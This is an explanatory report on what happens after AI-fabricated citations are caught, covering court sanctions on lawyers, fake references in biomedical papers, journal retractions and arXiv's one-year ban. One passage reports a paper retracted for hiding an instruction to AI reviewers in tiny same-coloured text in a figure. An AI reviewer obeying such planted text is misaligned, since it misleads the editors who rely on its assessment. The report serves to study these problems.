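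Even a sanctioned brief can contain errors that the judge did not report. The company that makes RealityCheck, a citation checker, ran it on the brief in *Fletcher* and says it found every false authority the court had identified and seven more errors, including fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. IT Brief Australia reported the claim, but the company has a commercial interest in it. If the claim is correct, courts undercount errors that are harder to detect, even in the briefs they examine most closely.

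Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would fill gaps in the database, but it would still miss errors that nobody caught. Researchers would learn more by drawing random samples of briefs from before 2022 and from each year since, and having people read the cited cases without knowing each brief's filing date.

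A recent decision makes such a study possible. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the court said confirming that a citation is real and roughly relevant is not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". The ruling is binding precedent in that region, so if lawyers check for whatever courts punish, misstated holdings should now become rarer there than in the rest of the country.

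## What lawyers do after they are caught

The filings and orders in individual cases give some evidence of whether lawyers learned anything from being caught, which case counts cannot show. A lawyer accused of citing invented cases has to explain what happened, and some go on to cite more invented cases.

### How lawyers explain the errors

Two news organisations reviewed these explanations in 2025, both starting from Charlotin's database. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes mainly from court records. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviews 23 cases that all ended in sanctions. At least two lawyers seem to appear in both.

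404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer who had taken on an appeal for free said he had hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief and filed it without looking at the cases. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline and a draft by his paralegal. Similarly, the most common excuse in Belanger's review was that the lawyer had not known that anyone had used AI. This is a limited defence, because lawyers who offer it still admit that they did not check.

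Other lawyers said they had not known that AI invents cases. That was believable in 2023, but in late 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Illinois wrote that any lawyer still unaware of the danger "is living in a cloud". More recent excuses are narrower. An Oklahoma lawyer said he had asked ChatGPT only to make his writing more persuasive and had not expected it to add citations. An Alabama lawyer said he knew ChatGPT was unreliable but had trusted a Microsoft Word plug-in, which turned out to run on ChatGPT. He said he had avoided the state bar's research service because switching between windows on his laptop was tedious. If he was telling the truth, a small inconvenience can keep a busy lawyer from checking.

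A few explanations were false. A New York lawyer first admitted using Microsoft's Copilot, then claimed that hackers had altered his draft, and returned to his first account after a lunch break. A Louisiana lawyer blamed a Westlaw research tool. When the judge demanded the search history, it emerged that a suspended lawyer had done the research, and she conceded that Westlaw had not produced the fake citations.

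Lawyers give these accounts hoping for a lower penalty, so the accounts are poor evidence of why anyone failed to check. False accounts are better evidence of concealment, but neither review counts them.

### Whether admitting the error helps

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, comparing how the lawyers responded when an error was discovered with how the courts treated them. Nearly all the gravest errors led to serious consequences. But serious consequences were much less common for lawyers who promptly admitted the error, and more common for those who misled the court, blamed others or made further errors after being told of the first one.

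Honesty may not explain the milder treatment, because lawyers may find minor errors easier to admit than grave ones. In a hypothetical set of 50 minor cases and 50 grave ones, judges ignore candour and impose severe penalties in 20% of the minor cases and 90% of the grave ones. If 80% of lawyers admit a minor error but only 30% admit a grave one, 39% of those who admit their error will receive severe penalties, compared with 74% of those who do not.

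Judges also have a legal reason to write about evasions. Where they must find bad faith, as in New York's federal courts, a lawyer's lie can prove it. Candour probably does lead to leniency there, because it leaves the judge without evidence needed for that finding.

The cases also leave out lawyers who successfully hid the truth. If a lawyer falsely claims to have filed the wrong draft by mistake and the judge believes it, the case may look like an honest error. The penalties for exposed lies therefore overstate the average penalty for lying. The earlier comparison of lying and admitting depended on the chance of exposure, which can't be determined from court records.

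Some judges say they would have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been honest. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that her court, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, would probably have done so if the lawyer, Heather Hersh, had been more forthcoming. Hersh had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Asked how she had verified them, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI.

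The judges sent her more questions. This time she named six legal databases and admitted using AI, but said it was only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her. They had read the case summaries on three of the sites and had not found the quotations. A fourth site had no summaries, and the other two were AI products.

A federal appeals court fined Hersh $2,500 for the unchecked brief and for misleading the court. Even with both offences, the fine was below the $3,000 median for American lawyers. Elrod noted that an admonition may be enough for a first, unintentional offence by a lawyer who has apologised. If Hersh had been honest, she might therefore have saved no more than $2,500 and avoided some bad publicity.

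Publicity may matter more to sanctioned lawyers than the fine. A Hawaii lawyer fined $100 told 404 Media that a local news story about the fine "doesn't help with business", and that other lawyers' sanctions were public but almost impossible to find. The lawyer also said that nearly everyone uses AI and that it becomes a problem only for those who get caught.

Judges do not reward candour consistently. *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a California lawyer received no penalty for a fake citation after she promptly corrected her brief and said her firm had acted to prevent a repeat. But *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Duane Morris, 2026) reports that another lawyer admitted without reservation to citing one nonexistent case, and the judge fined him only $250 but also referred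 him to a disciplinary committee and found him inadequate to represent the plaintiff class.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), by contrast, a government lawyer who had filed invented quotations and then lacked candour received only a public reprimand. The judge thought serious sanctions would normally be justified but took account of the damage to the lawyer's career. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) reports that the lawyer had resigned or been fired.

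### Judges' own errors

Rule 11 does not apply to a judge's own orders, so judges whose orders contain AI errors show how people respond when they do not face a fine. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ask what had happened, and in October he published their replies. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

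The judges, like many of the sanctioned lawyers, attributed the error to an assistant, and they explained it about three months late. Fear of a fine cannot explain the delay, but embarrassment might. Lowering fines might therefore do less to encourage candour than the deterrence model implies.

Two cases are limited evidence, and there are few others. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, counts four instances involving judges in 2025 and four more in 2026 up to late July. Lawyers may be reluctant to accuse a judge they will have to appear before again, so some errors probably go unreported.

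### Repeating the error after a warning

Some lawyers keep citing invented cases after an opponent or a judge has pointed them out, but before any court has punished the lawyers. This repetition shows that a warning failed, but it isn't evidence that a penalty failed.

*Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes a New York mortgage appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*. The borrower's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases, and the bank asked for sanctions. The borrower's side first blamed citation or formatting mistakes, then cited more fake cases. Across five filings, it cited at least 23 invented cases, more than half of them after the bank had raised the problem. At oral argument, the borrower's lawyer said that 90% of the citations were accurate.

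The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the invented cases and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. It also fined the borrower $2,500 and suspected that he had written some of the papers himself. If so, part of the failure was that the lawyer filed a client's work without checking it.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, Affable's lawyer, who worked alone, filed a brief full of false citations in June 2025. Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, and NYSBA's article reports that he cited more false authorities in his response and again in a new brief. In August he apologised for what he called a "clerical error", according to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025). In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*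 (2026) quotes her as saying that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes".

The *Flycatcher* lawyer was not the only one who failed to check his response to an accusation of false citations, even though a lawyer in that position can be almost certain that somebody will look up the new ones. The New York lawyer with the hacking story filed an 88-page document on the day of his sanctions hearing, with a notice that AI had helped write some of the case summaries. The judges in *Fletcher* thought Hersh had probably used AI to write her first response to them.

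Lawyers who repeat AI errors after a warning cannot have been counting on a small chance of getting caught. They may have lacked the time, skill or research tools to do the work any other way, in which case a larger fine would not have helped much. But the court record overstates how often warnings fail, because judges seldom write about a lawyer who withdraws the brief and checks the next one.

### Repeating the error after a penalty

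The clearest case of a lawyer repeating the error after a penalty comes from Philadelphia. In February 2025 Judge Kai Scott fined a lawyer named Raja Rajan $2,500 for relying on AI in two motions and ordered him to take a training course. LawNext's *My Dear Miss Glory, the Robots Are Not People* (2025) quotes her finding that he had "outsourced his job to an algorithm". Almost a year later, in the same lawsuit, he filed another motion with six false citations, including one to a case that did not exist.

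Rajan had by then made some attempt at checking. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one chatbot wrote the motion and that he asked another to verify the citations (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026). The judge's standing order required lawyers who used AI to disclose it and to certify that they had verified every citation. Rajan argued that the order did not clearly require a human to do the verifying (Scott, 2026, *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*). He also asked the judge to limit the new penalty to $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. She fined him $5,000 and ordered more training.

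Rajan may have learned that he had to verify citations but not what counts as verification. Schwartz made a similar mistake in the Avianca case when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. A second chatbot is at least a different source, but it can also be wrong. Rajan would have discovered that the case didn't exist if he had looked it up in a legal database.

*Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado libel case, is harder to interpret. Two lawyers for the pillow manufacturer Mike Lindell, Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster, filed a brief in February 2025 with nearly thirty defective citations. They said they had filed an early draft by mistake and produced what they called the correct version. Wang (2025), in *Coomer v. Lindell*, the judge's first sanctions order, explains why she did not believe them:

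- The version that DeMaster had emailed to Kachouroff as final, the day before filing, contained the same errors as the filed brief.
- Notes attached to the "correct" version described changes made on April 24 and 25, two months after the filing and just after Wang had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.
- The "correct" version still contained two errors that Wang had not mentioned when she questioned Kachouroff in court. It also retained some that she had.

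In July 2025 Wang fined DeMaster $3,000 and Kachouroff and his firm another $3,000. She also noted that, a week after her April order, the same lawyers had quietly corrected two briefs in a Wisconsin case, removing citations to nonexistent cases. She thought this undermined Kachouroff's claim that the Colorado brief was out of character. Kachouroff told the ABA Journal (*Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*) that he had reviewed all his briefs after learning of the error, and that nobody should fault him for correcting mistakes.

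If his account is true, the threat of a sanction led to checking in a case over which the judge who made the threat had no authority. The checking also gave Wang evidence against him, which could discourage other lawyers from correcting old briefs while a judge is deciding their penalty.

After the trial, Kachouroff filed a brief that attributed a Kansas trial court's decision to a federal appeals court and misdescribed the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) quotes Wang's view that her earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact". Kachouroff said he had checked the citations, had used no generative AI apart from Westlaw's, and did not know how the error had arisen. Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* reports that Wang doubted the mistake was purely human but fined him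 $5,000 without deciding the question, because he should have caught it either way.

Wang's remark about the earlier sanctions may be too harsh. The first brief contained nearly thirty defective citations, including several to invented cases, whereas her complaint about the second concerned a single real case. Two briefs are too few to tell whether this reflects more care or just a search for the case name, which would have found the case.

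In July 2025, William Panichi, an Illinois lawyer, told an appeals court that if he could keep practising before it, "I'm not going to do it again". He received two more rounds of sanctions in August, but these don't establish that he broke his promise, because he may have filed the offending briefs before July.

### Firms that promised to check

Law firms often respond to a sanction, or the threat of one, by adopting a new policy. Gordon Rees, the large firm that faced three complaints about its citations, did so after the first, in an Alabama bankruptcy case. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* reports that the firm reimbursed other lawyers' fees and told the court that it had adopted a "cite checking policy". The judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible but not the firm. The December reprimand in a second case and an opponent's accusation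 in a third came later.

The opponent said the same partner had worked on both later cases, so at least those two may reflect one person's habits rather than the whole firm's. Even if the unresolved accusation about the third brief is correct, a large firm files many briefs, and a few bad ones do not show whether the policy reduced the error rate.

Two smaller firms provide clearer evidence that a written policy is not enough. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case that NYSBA's article describes, a junior lawyer filed false citations after she and her two supervisors had all attended a course on AI ethics. The firm then restricted its lawyers to one approved AI product. It later emerged that she had broken the policy and had drafted at least ten filings containing AI errors, and she told the judge she had been lazy.

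In June 2025 another judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in a different case, though Elrod does not say that AI was involved. Hersh swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the brief with the 16 invented quotations.

A Texas lawyer in 404 Media's review adopted a more promising policy. He banned his staff from using AI and required anyone who helped draft a document to give him a printout of each cited case, with the relevant passage marked. The printout proves the case exists, and the marked passage lets him judge in a minute or two whether the case supports the argument. Because the rule covers every citation, it would also catch errors if someone ignored the ban.

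No published evidence shows that this policy, or any other that a firm adopted after a sanction, was still working a year later. Judges often order changes without arranging to test them. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* reported that a judge in Maine had told a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm. In January, a Philadelphia judge ordered another lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, as a lesson to others.

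A few orders make repeat errors easier to catch. In *Billups*, the judge required the firm to audit itself and report back, and required the three lawyers to send the sanctions order to the judge in each of their pending cases. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama order, in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, that must be filed in each of the lawyer's cases for twelve months. The filings give other judges and opponents a reason to look up his citations, much as the British tax authority learned from audits which later returns to doubt. The order should do more than a one-time fine to keep him checking, at least until the twelve months are over.

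### How many sanctioned lawyers do it again

Nobody appears to have calculated what share of sanctioned lawyers file false citations again. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one of her 114 American cases up to October 2025. Four were in two cases each, and the fifth, Panichi, was in four within 30 days.

Her count does not measure how often lawyers reoffend after a penalty. Kachouroff is one of the five, but his second penalty came after the count ended. The count does not include Rajan, and a later one of the same kind would also have missed him because both of his offences occurred in the same lawsuit. Many of the 114 cases were only a few months old, so the lawyers involved had little time to reoffend.

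The Bloomberg Law article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* suggests that central reporting of sanctions could help show whether larger sanctions deter offenders. But the courts would report only totals, which could not show whether the same lawyers are sanctioned repeatedly.

A proper study would follow lawyers rather than cases. Researchers could take the American lawyers in Charlotin's database and randomly sample their briefs from the year before the offence, and from six months, one year and two years after the penalty. Readers who did not know the dates would check every citation and holding. The earlier sample should exclude the brief that got the lawyer caught, because almost anyone's later work would look better than their worst. If the share of briefs with a false citation fell from one in five to one in ten, about 200 briefs from each period would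 usually be enough to detect the change. The study would need more if many of the briefs came from the same few lawyers.

Such a study could also separate the effect of a fine from that of getting caught, which the tax research could not do. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, and some judges fine lawyers for errors that others only warn them about. If lawyers who were assigned strict judges wrote more accurate briefs two years later than those who were assigned lenient ones, the fine would be the likely reason.

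The researchers would have to track people who stop practising or give up AI. According to Pfefferkorn, Panichi has reportedly begun winding down his practice, and Kachouroff told Wang that he does not intend to return to trial work because of his health. If neither files another false citation, that may only be because they are filing very few briefs.

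## Retractions and bans for unchecked AI content in research

Avianca's lawyers had a reason to look up the cases Schwartz cited, but a scientific paper has no such opponent, so a fabricated reference can remain in a published paper for years. However, databases list most scientific papers, so researchers can check millions of references at once and estimate how many fabricated ones went unnoticed, which no one has yet done for court filings.

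### An audit of 2.5 million papers

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet*. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the audit covered 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

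For each of these 97.1 million references, software looked up the identifier and compared the record with the reference. If they differed in more than formatting, the software searched for the cited title in four databases. It classed titles found in none of them as fabricated, and real titles with the wrong identifier as ordinary errors.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

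According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. If that rate holds for the whole audit, about 360 of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated were wrongly flagged. The researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

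The audit probably missed a large share of invented references. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if someone, or a publisher's software, had attached a different paper's identifier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by searching scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references and measuring how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. It estimates that papers added in August 2025 alone to PubMed Central, the archive from which Topaz's team drew its sample, contained 8,140 hallucinated references, twice as many as the audit found in three years.

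Zhao and colleagues cannot identify which individual references are fake, and their estimate would be too high if anything else made titles harder to match after 2022. Still, both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. Topaz's team also mentions other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central includes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers from 2025, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria, that contained a total of 15 fabricated references. The timing does fit AI, because papers written with chatbots in 2023 would have reached journals some months later. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in subfields where more of the writing looked AI-assisted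 (a correlation of 0.44). AI is probably the main cause, but an editor can't assume it explains any particular fabricated reference.

### How rarely journals acted

Publishers had done nothing about more than 98% of the affected papers by February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz put the figure at 98.4% in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). That leaves about 45 of the 2,810 papers, and some of those may have received only a correction, which is a mild penalty at most.

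This figure somewhat understates the risk the authors faced. Retractions are slow, and about three quarters of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025, assuming journals published at an even pace. Editors also cannot act on a fake that nobody has reported.

Even so, an author deciding whether to check had little to fear. Suppose that checking a paper's references takes $50 worth of time, and that an unchecked list has a 20% chance of containing a fake. If a fake has a 1.6% chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty has to cost the author more than about $15,600 for checking to be worthwhile. A young researcher who lost a job over a retraction could lose that much. But if journals caught ten times as many fakes, a penalty of about $1,600 would be enough. Software can raise the chance of getting caught more easily than editors can make retraction more painful.

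Journals also miss fake references that are already public. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 manuscripts from bioRxiv, a biology repository, into journals. All had unmatched references, and about 85% of the hallucinated ones remained in the published versions. The manuscripts had gone through at least one round of review, and their authors could have corrected the references at any point.

### Correct the paper or retract it

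In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, call for journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this might make other authors check their references. Topaz disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that journals should retract an article if the fake references are central to its conclusions, and gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He prefers a correction when one or two fakes are incidental. Since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, his rule would spare most of them from retraction.

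Publishers seem closer to Topaz's view. Taylor & Francis said it sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to the author, and usually rejects them only if the fakes make up more than a small share of the list or damage the paper as a whole. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Sending a manuscript back keeps the fake reference out of print, but the author loses little more than time. Authors who know the publisher checks references may leave the checking to the publisher.

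The 2025 retraction guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics can support both views. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a small error calls for a correction if it does not affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct. Retraction is for unreliable findings, misconduct or misrepresentation. The guidance lists undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation, alongside fraud and identity theft. The committee's chair told Retraction Watch that the main reason for the revision was systematic abuse of peer review, such as paper mills, so the committee may not have had careless but genuine researchers in mind.

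The guidance, read literally, treats hidden AI use more severely than a minor false reference. If two researchers each publish a paper with one incidental fake reference, the one who declared using AI can expect a correction, while the one who didn't may face a retraction. This gives researchers a reason to disclose AI use before publication, but it may also give those who didn't a reason to deny it afterwards. When asked about the fake reference, they can blame a mix-up in their notes and hope for a correction, whereas admitting AI use would give the editor a ground for retraction.

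The guidance also lets editors retract a paper when there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, even without proof that anyone used AI.

### What the retraction records show

No study of retraction records appears to reliably count papers retracted over AI-generated text or references. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026) comes closest. It analyses 3,974 retracted papers from the Retraction Watch Database, which records the reasons for each retraction. The study treats one of these reasons, "Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content", as a sign of generative AI in any retraction since November 2022.

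But the study does not report how many papers that filter selected. The filter uses the date of retraction rather than publication, so it can include text from older paraphrasing software. At Sichuan Normal University in China, where computer-generated content was among the leading reasons for retraction, the median time from publication to retraction was 1,238 days. At least half of the university's retracted papers must therefore have appeared before ChatGPT's release.

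The median time to retraction for all the retracted papers was 672 days. The study argues that AI-related retractions are faster, at around 600 days, but the times it gives are for whole institutions, not for the AI-related papers alone. The database category also covers bad AI output and hidden use of AI together, so it can't show whether editors were punishing the bad output or the hidden use.

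*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often journals retract AI-assisted papers. It searched titles and abstracts for 12 words that language models overuse. In 2024, these words appeared in 262 of 1,657 retracted papers (15.8%) and 245,741 of about 3 million published ones (8.1%). On these figures, journals retracted about one in 940 papers that used the words and one in 2,000 that did not. The difference may have nothing to do with AI errors, since weaker papers may be more likely both to use AI and to be retracted. Many authors also use AI legitimately to translate their work.

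The grounds for retraction are clearer in individual cases, some of which involve a different kind of concealment. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an engineering journal that retracted a paper containing an instruction to AI reviewers, hidden in a figure in tiny letters the same colour as the graph.

The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* case is closer to the Avianca case. In May 2026 the journal's two editors and deputy editor published an editorial in it on academic freedom. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references either did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three for details to verify the references, but their answers did not resolve its concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, citing the references and the lack of an adequate explanation, not hidden AI use. Retraction Watch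 does not report that anyone admitted using AI.

The retraction took about six months, far less than the median, and came after press coverage, which most fabricated references never receive. In another case, a hospital librarian in England became suspicious of an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* only because a colleague could not find two of its references. Twelve of the article's 14 references did not exist.

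### Authors after a retraction

Most research on the consequences of retraction predates AI, and much of it examines what happens to the retracted paper rather than to its author. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025) summarises studies which found that other researchers cite a paper less after its retraction but do not stop citing it, and that most of the later citations are positive. Losing citations reduces an author's standing somewhat, but it does not show whether the author took more care with the next paper.

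Findings about established scientists may also not apply to the people who now cite invented papers. Zhao and colleagues found that last-named authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, but were publishing at nearly the same rate by 2025. They have less of a reputation to lose than a senior professor, and if AI lets them write papers quickly, losing one paper matters less.

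Topaz's 2,810 papers could provide a better test. Publishers had taken no action on nearly all of them, so researchers could compare the later papers of authors who had a paper retracted with those of authors who made the same kind of error and faced no action. Software could check the later reference lists, so the study would take much less work than one of lawyers' briefs. The roughly 45 papers that publishers had acted on are too few for this comparison, but the number should grow if publishers act on the audit. Researchers would have to match authors by how many fake references they had cited, because editors are more likely to retract the worst papers.

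### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI's output. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Researchers use preprints to share papers before peer review, so this requirement removes much of the reason to use arXiv. The wording that 404 Media quotes gives no end date for the requirement. The Next Web called the policy the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for unchecked AI text.

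Dietterich's examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and comments that a chatbot left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a reminder to replace sample figures with real ones. The ban, which CERN Courier (2026) called a "one-strike rule", does not apply to AI use as such.

The announcement may not have reached everyone it was meant to deter. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that Dietterich made it in a thread on the social network X rather than on a formal arXiv page.

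The ban applies to every author of the paper. Dietterich, quoted in FlowingData (2026), explains that each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. This is harsh on a co-author who ran the experiments and never saw the reference list. That person may lose a year of submissions for trusting a colleague who pasted in an invented reference.

There is still a case for holding every author fully liable. People who share a task may leave the checking to each other, as Skitka's two-person crews perhaps did, but an author who is fully liable can't safely assume that a coauthor has checked. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references are already much rarer in papers by larger teams. This could be because more people read the draft, though large teams may also differ in their fields, experience and use of AI.

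The high standard of proof protects people from bans over a misspelled title or an obscure but genuine source. Authors can also work out from it exactly what to remove. Deleting a chatbot's stray comment is proofreading, but it also hides that a chatbot wrote the passage, and an author could do it without checking any claims. An author could remove the other main risk, invented references, by looking up every title without reading the papers. The ban therefore encourages the same narrow checking as a fine for invented cases. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated references to real papers are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them reliably.

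### Whether arXiv can enforce it

The usual objection is that arXiv cannot enforce the rule. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), the researcher Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv's staff could do so at such a scale, and adds that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

Figures from before the ban support him. Zhao and colleagues, one of whom founded arXiv, had access to 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators rejected many papers with fake references without looking for them, but 78.8% of the fakes still passed moderation. If every rejected fake had led to a ban, the chance of a penalty would have been about 21%, far above the 1.6%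 in the biomedical journals. The real chance may be much lower, because moderators can reject a paper without noticing its fake references.

Automatic checking would help, but the available tools raise too many false alarms to serve as proof. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 71 genuine and 33 with problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 genuine references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33.

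arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October 2026, and those in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 30 references each. At HalluCiteChecker's error rate, screening them all would produce roughly 350,000 false alarms a month. If 0.39% of references were hallucinated, as in August 2025, there would be about 5,000 real fakes among them. Three test documents are a small basis for this estimate, and arXiv could cut the work by looking only at papers with several warnings. Moderators would then miss most papers with a single fake, which are common.

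Academic conferences have fewer papers to screen and have gone further. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected without review those confirmed to contain fake references. The checker also had a significant rate of false alarms. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026 and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them. Authors who expect every paper to be checked face scrutiny almost as certain as in the accountability experiments. The results of ICLR's and ACL's next rounds of screening could therefore be better evidence about deterrence than arXiv's ban is.

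### What would show that the ban worked

arXiv does not appear to have published the number of authors it has banned, and no study has compared fabricated references before and after May 2026. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025.

Simply comparing the two periods would mislead, because the numbers were already rising steeply and a ban could slow that rise without reversing it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found suspect references in 20 papers (0.28%) from ACL and related conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

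Repositories without a similar ban could serve as a comparison. If, for example, arXiv's rate went from 0.6% to 0.7% in the year after the announcement while bioRxiv's doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, the ban might have worked despite arXiv's increase. The comparison would have to include rejected manuscripts as well as accepted ones, since stricter moderation would lower the rate among posted papers even if authors were no more careful. It would also have to account for careless authors who moved to another repository.

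The period after September 2026 is less useful for judging the ban. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions a month. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported that the limit was a response to a surge in papers, which arXiv's scientific director blamed mainly on AI tools. Submissions had doubled in two years, and moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026). The total kept rising after the limit took effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But the limit affects the most prolific authors most, so it could change the rate of fake references regardless of the ban's effect.

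Researchers still could not tell better checking from concealment by counting fake references alone. They would need at least two other measures, which should change differently depending on how authors responded.

| Authors' response | Invented references | Real references that don't support the claim | Signs of AI in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sources | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
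| Look up titles only | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Disguise AI text | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Stop using AI | Fewer | Probably fewer | Fewer |

arXiv could also run an experiment. It could tell a random half of authors, before they upload a paper, that software will look up every reference and that an invented one may lead to a ban. If the papers they then submitted contained fewer fakes than the other half's, the warning would be the reason. To find out whether the effect lasted, arXiv could check the same authors' submissions a year later without repeating the message.

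## Disclosure rules and hidden AI use

Hidden AI use is harder to count than fake references, because an author who checks every reference and says nothing about AI leaves no error to find. Researchers have to compare declared AI use with an estimate of actual use. Scientific journals are the best place to try this, because since 2023 many have asked authors to disclose AI use, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake.

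### How much AI use goes undeclared

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Almost all of these policies (3,556) allowed AI but required authors to disclose its use. Only 27 journals banned it.

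To estimate how much authors used AI, He and Bu looked at the adjectives in abstracts, because language models use some adjectives more often than people do. Suppose an adjective makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human writing and 11 in every 1,000 in AI writing. If it makes up 3 in 1,000 in one month's abstracts, the most likely explanation is that 20% of the text came from AI. The method compares all the adjectives at once and picks the AI share that fits best. It estimates AI use across a group of papers, but can't identify which ones involved AI or show whether AI wrote a passage or only polished it.

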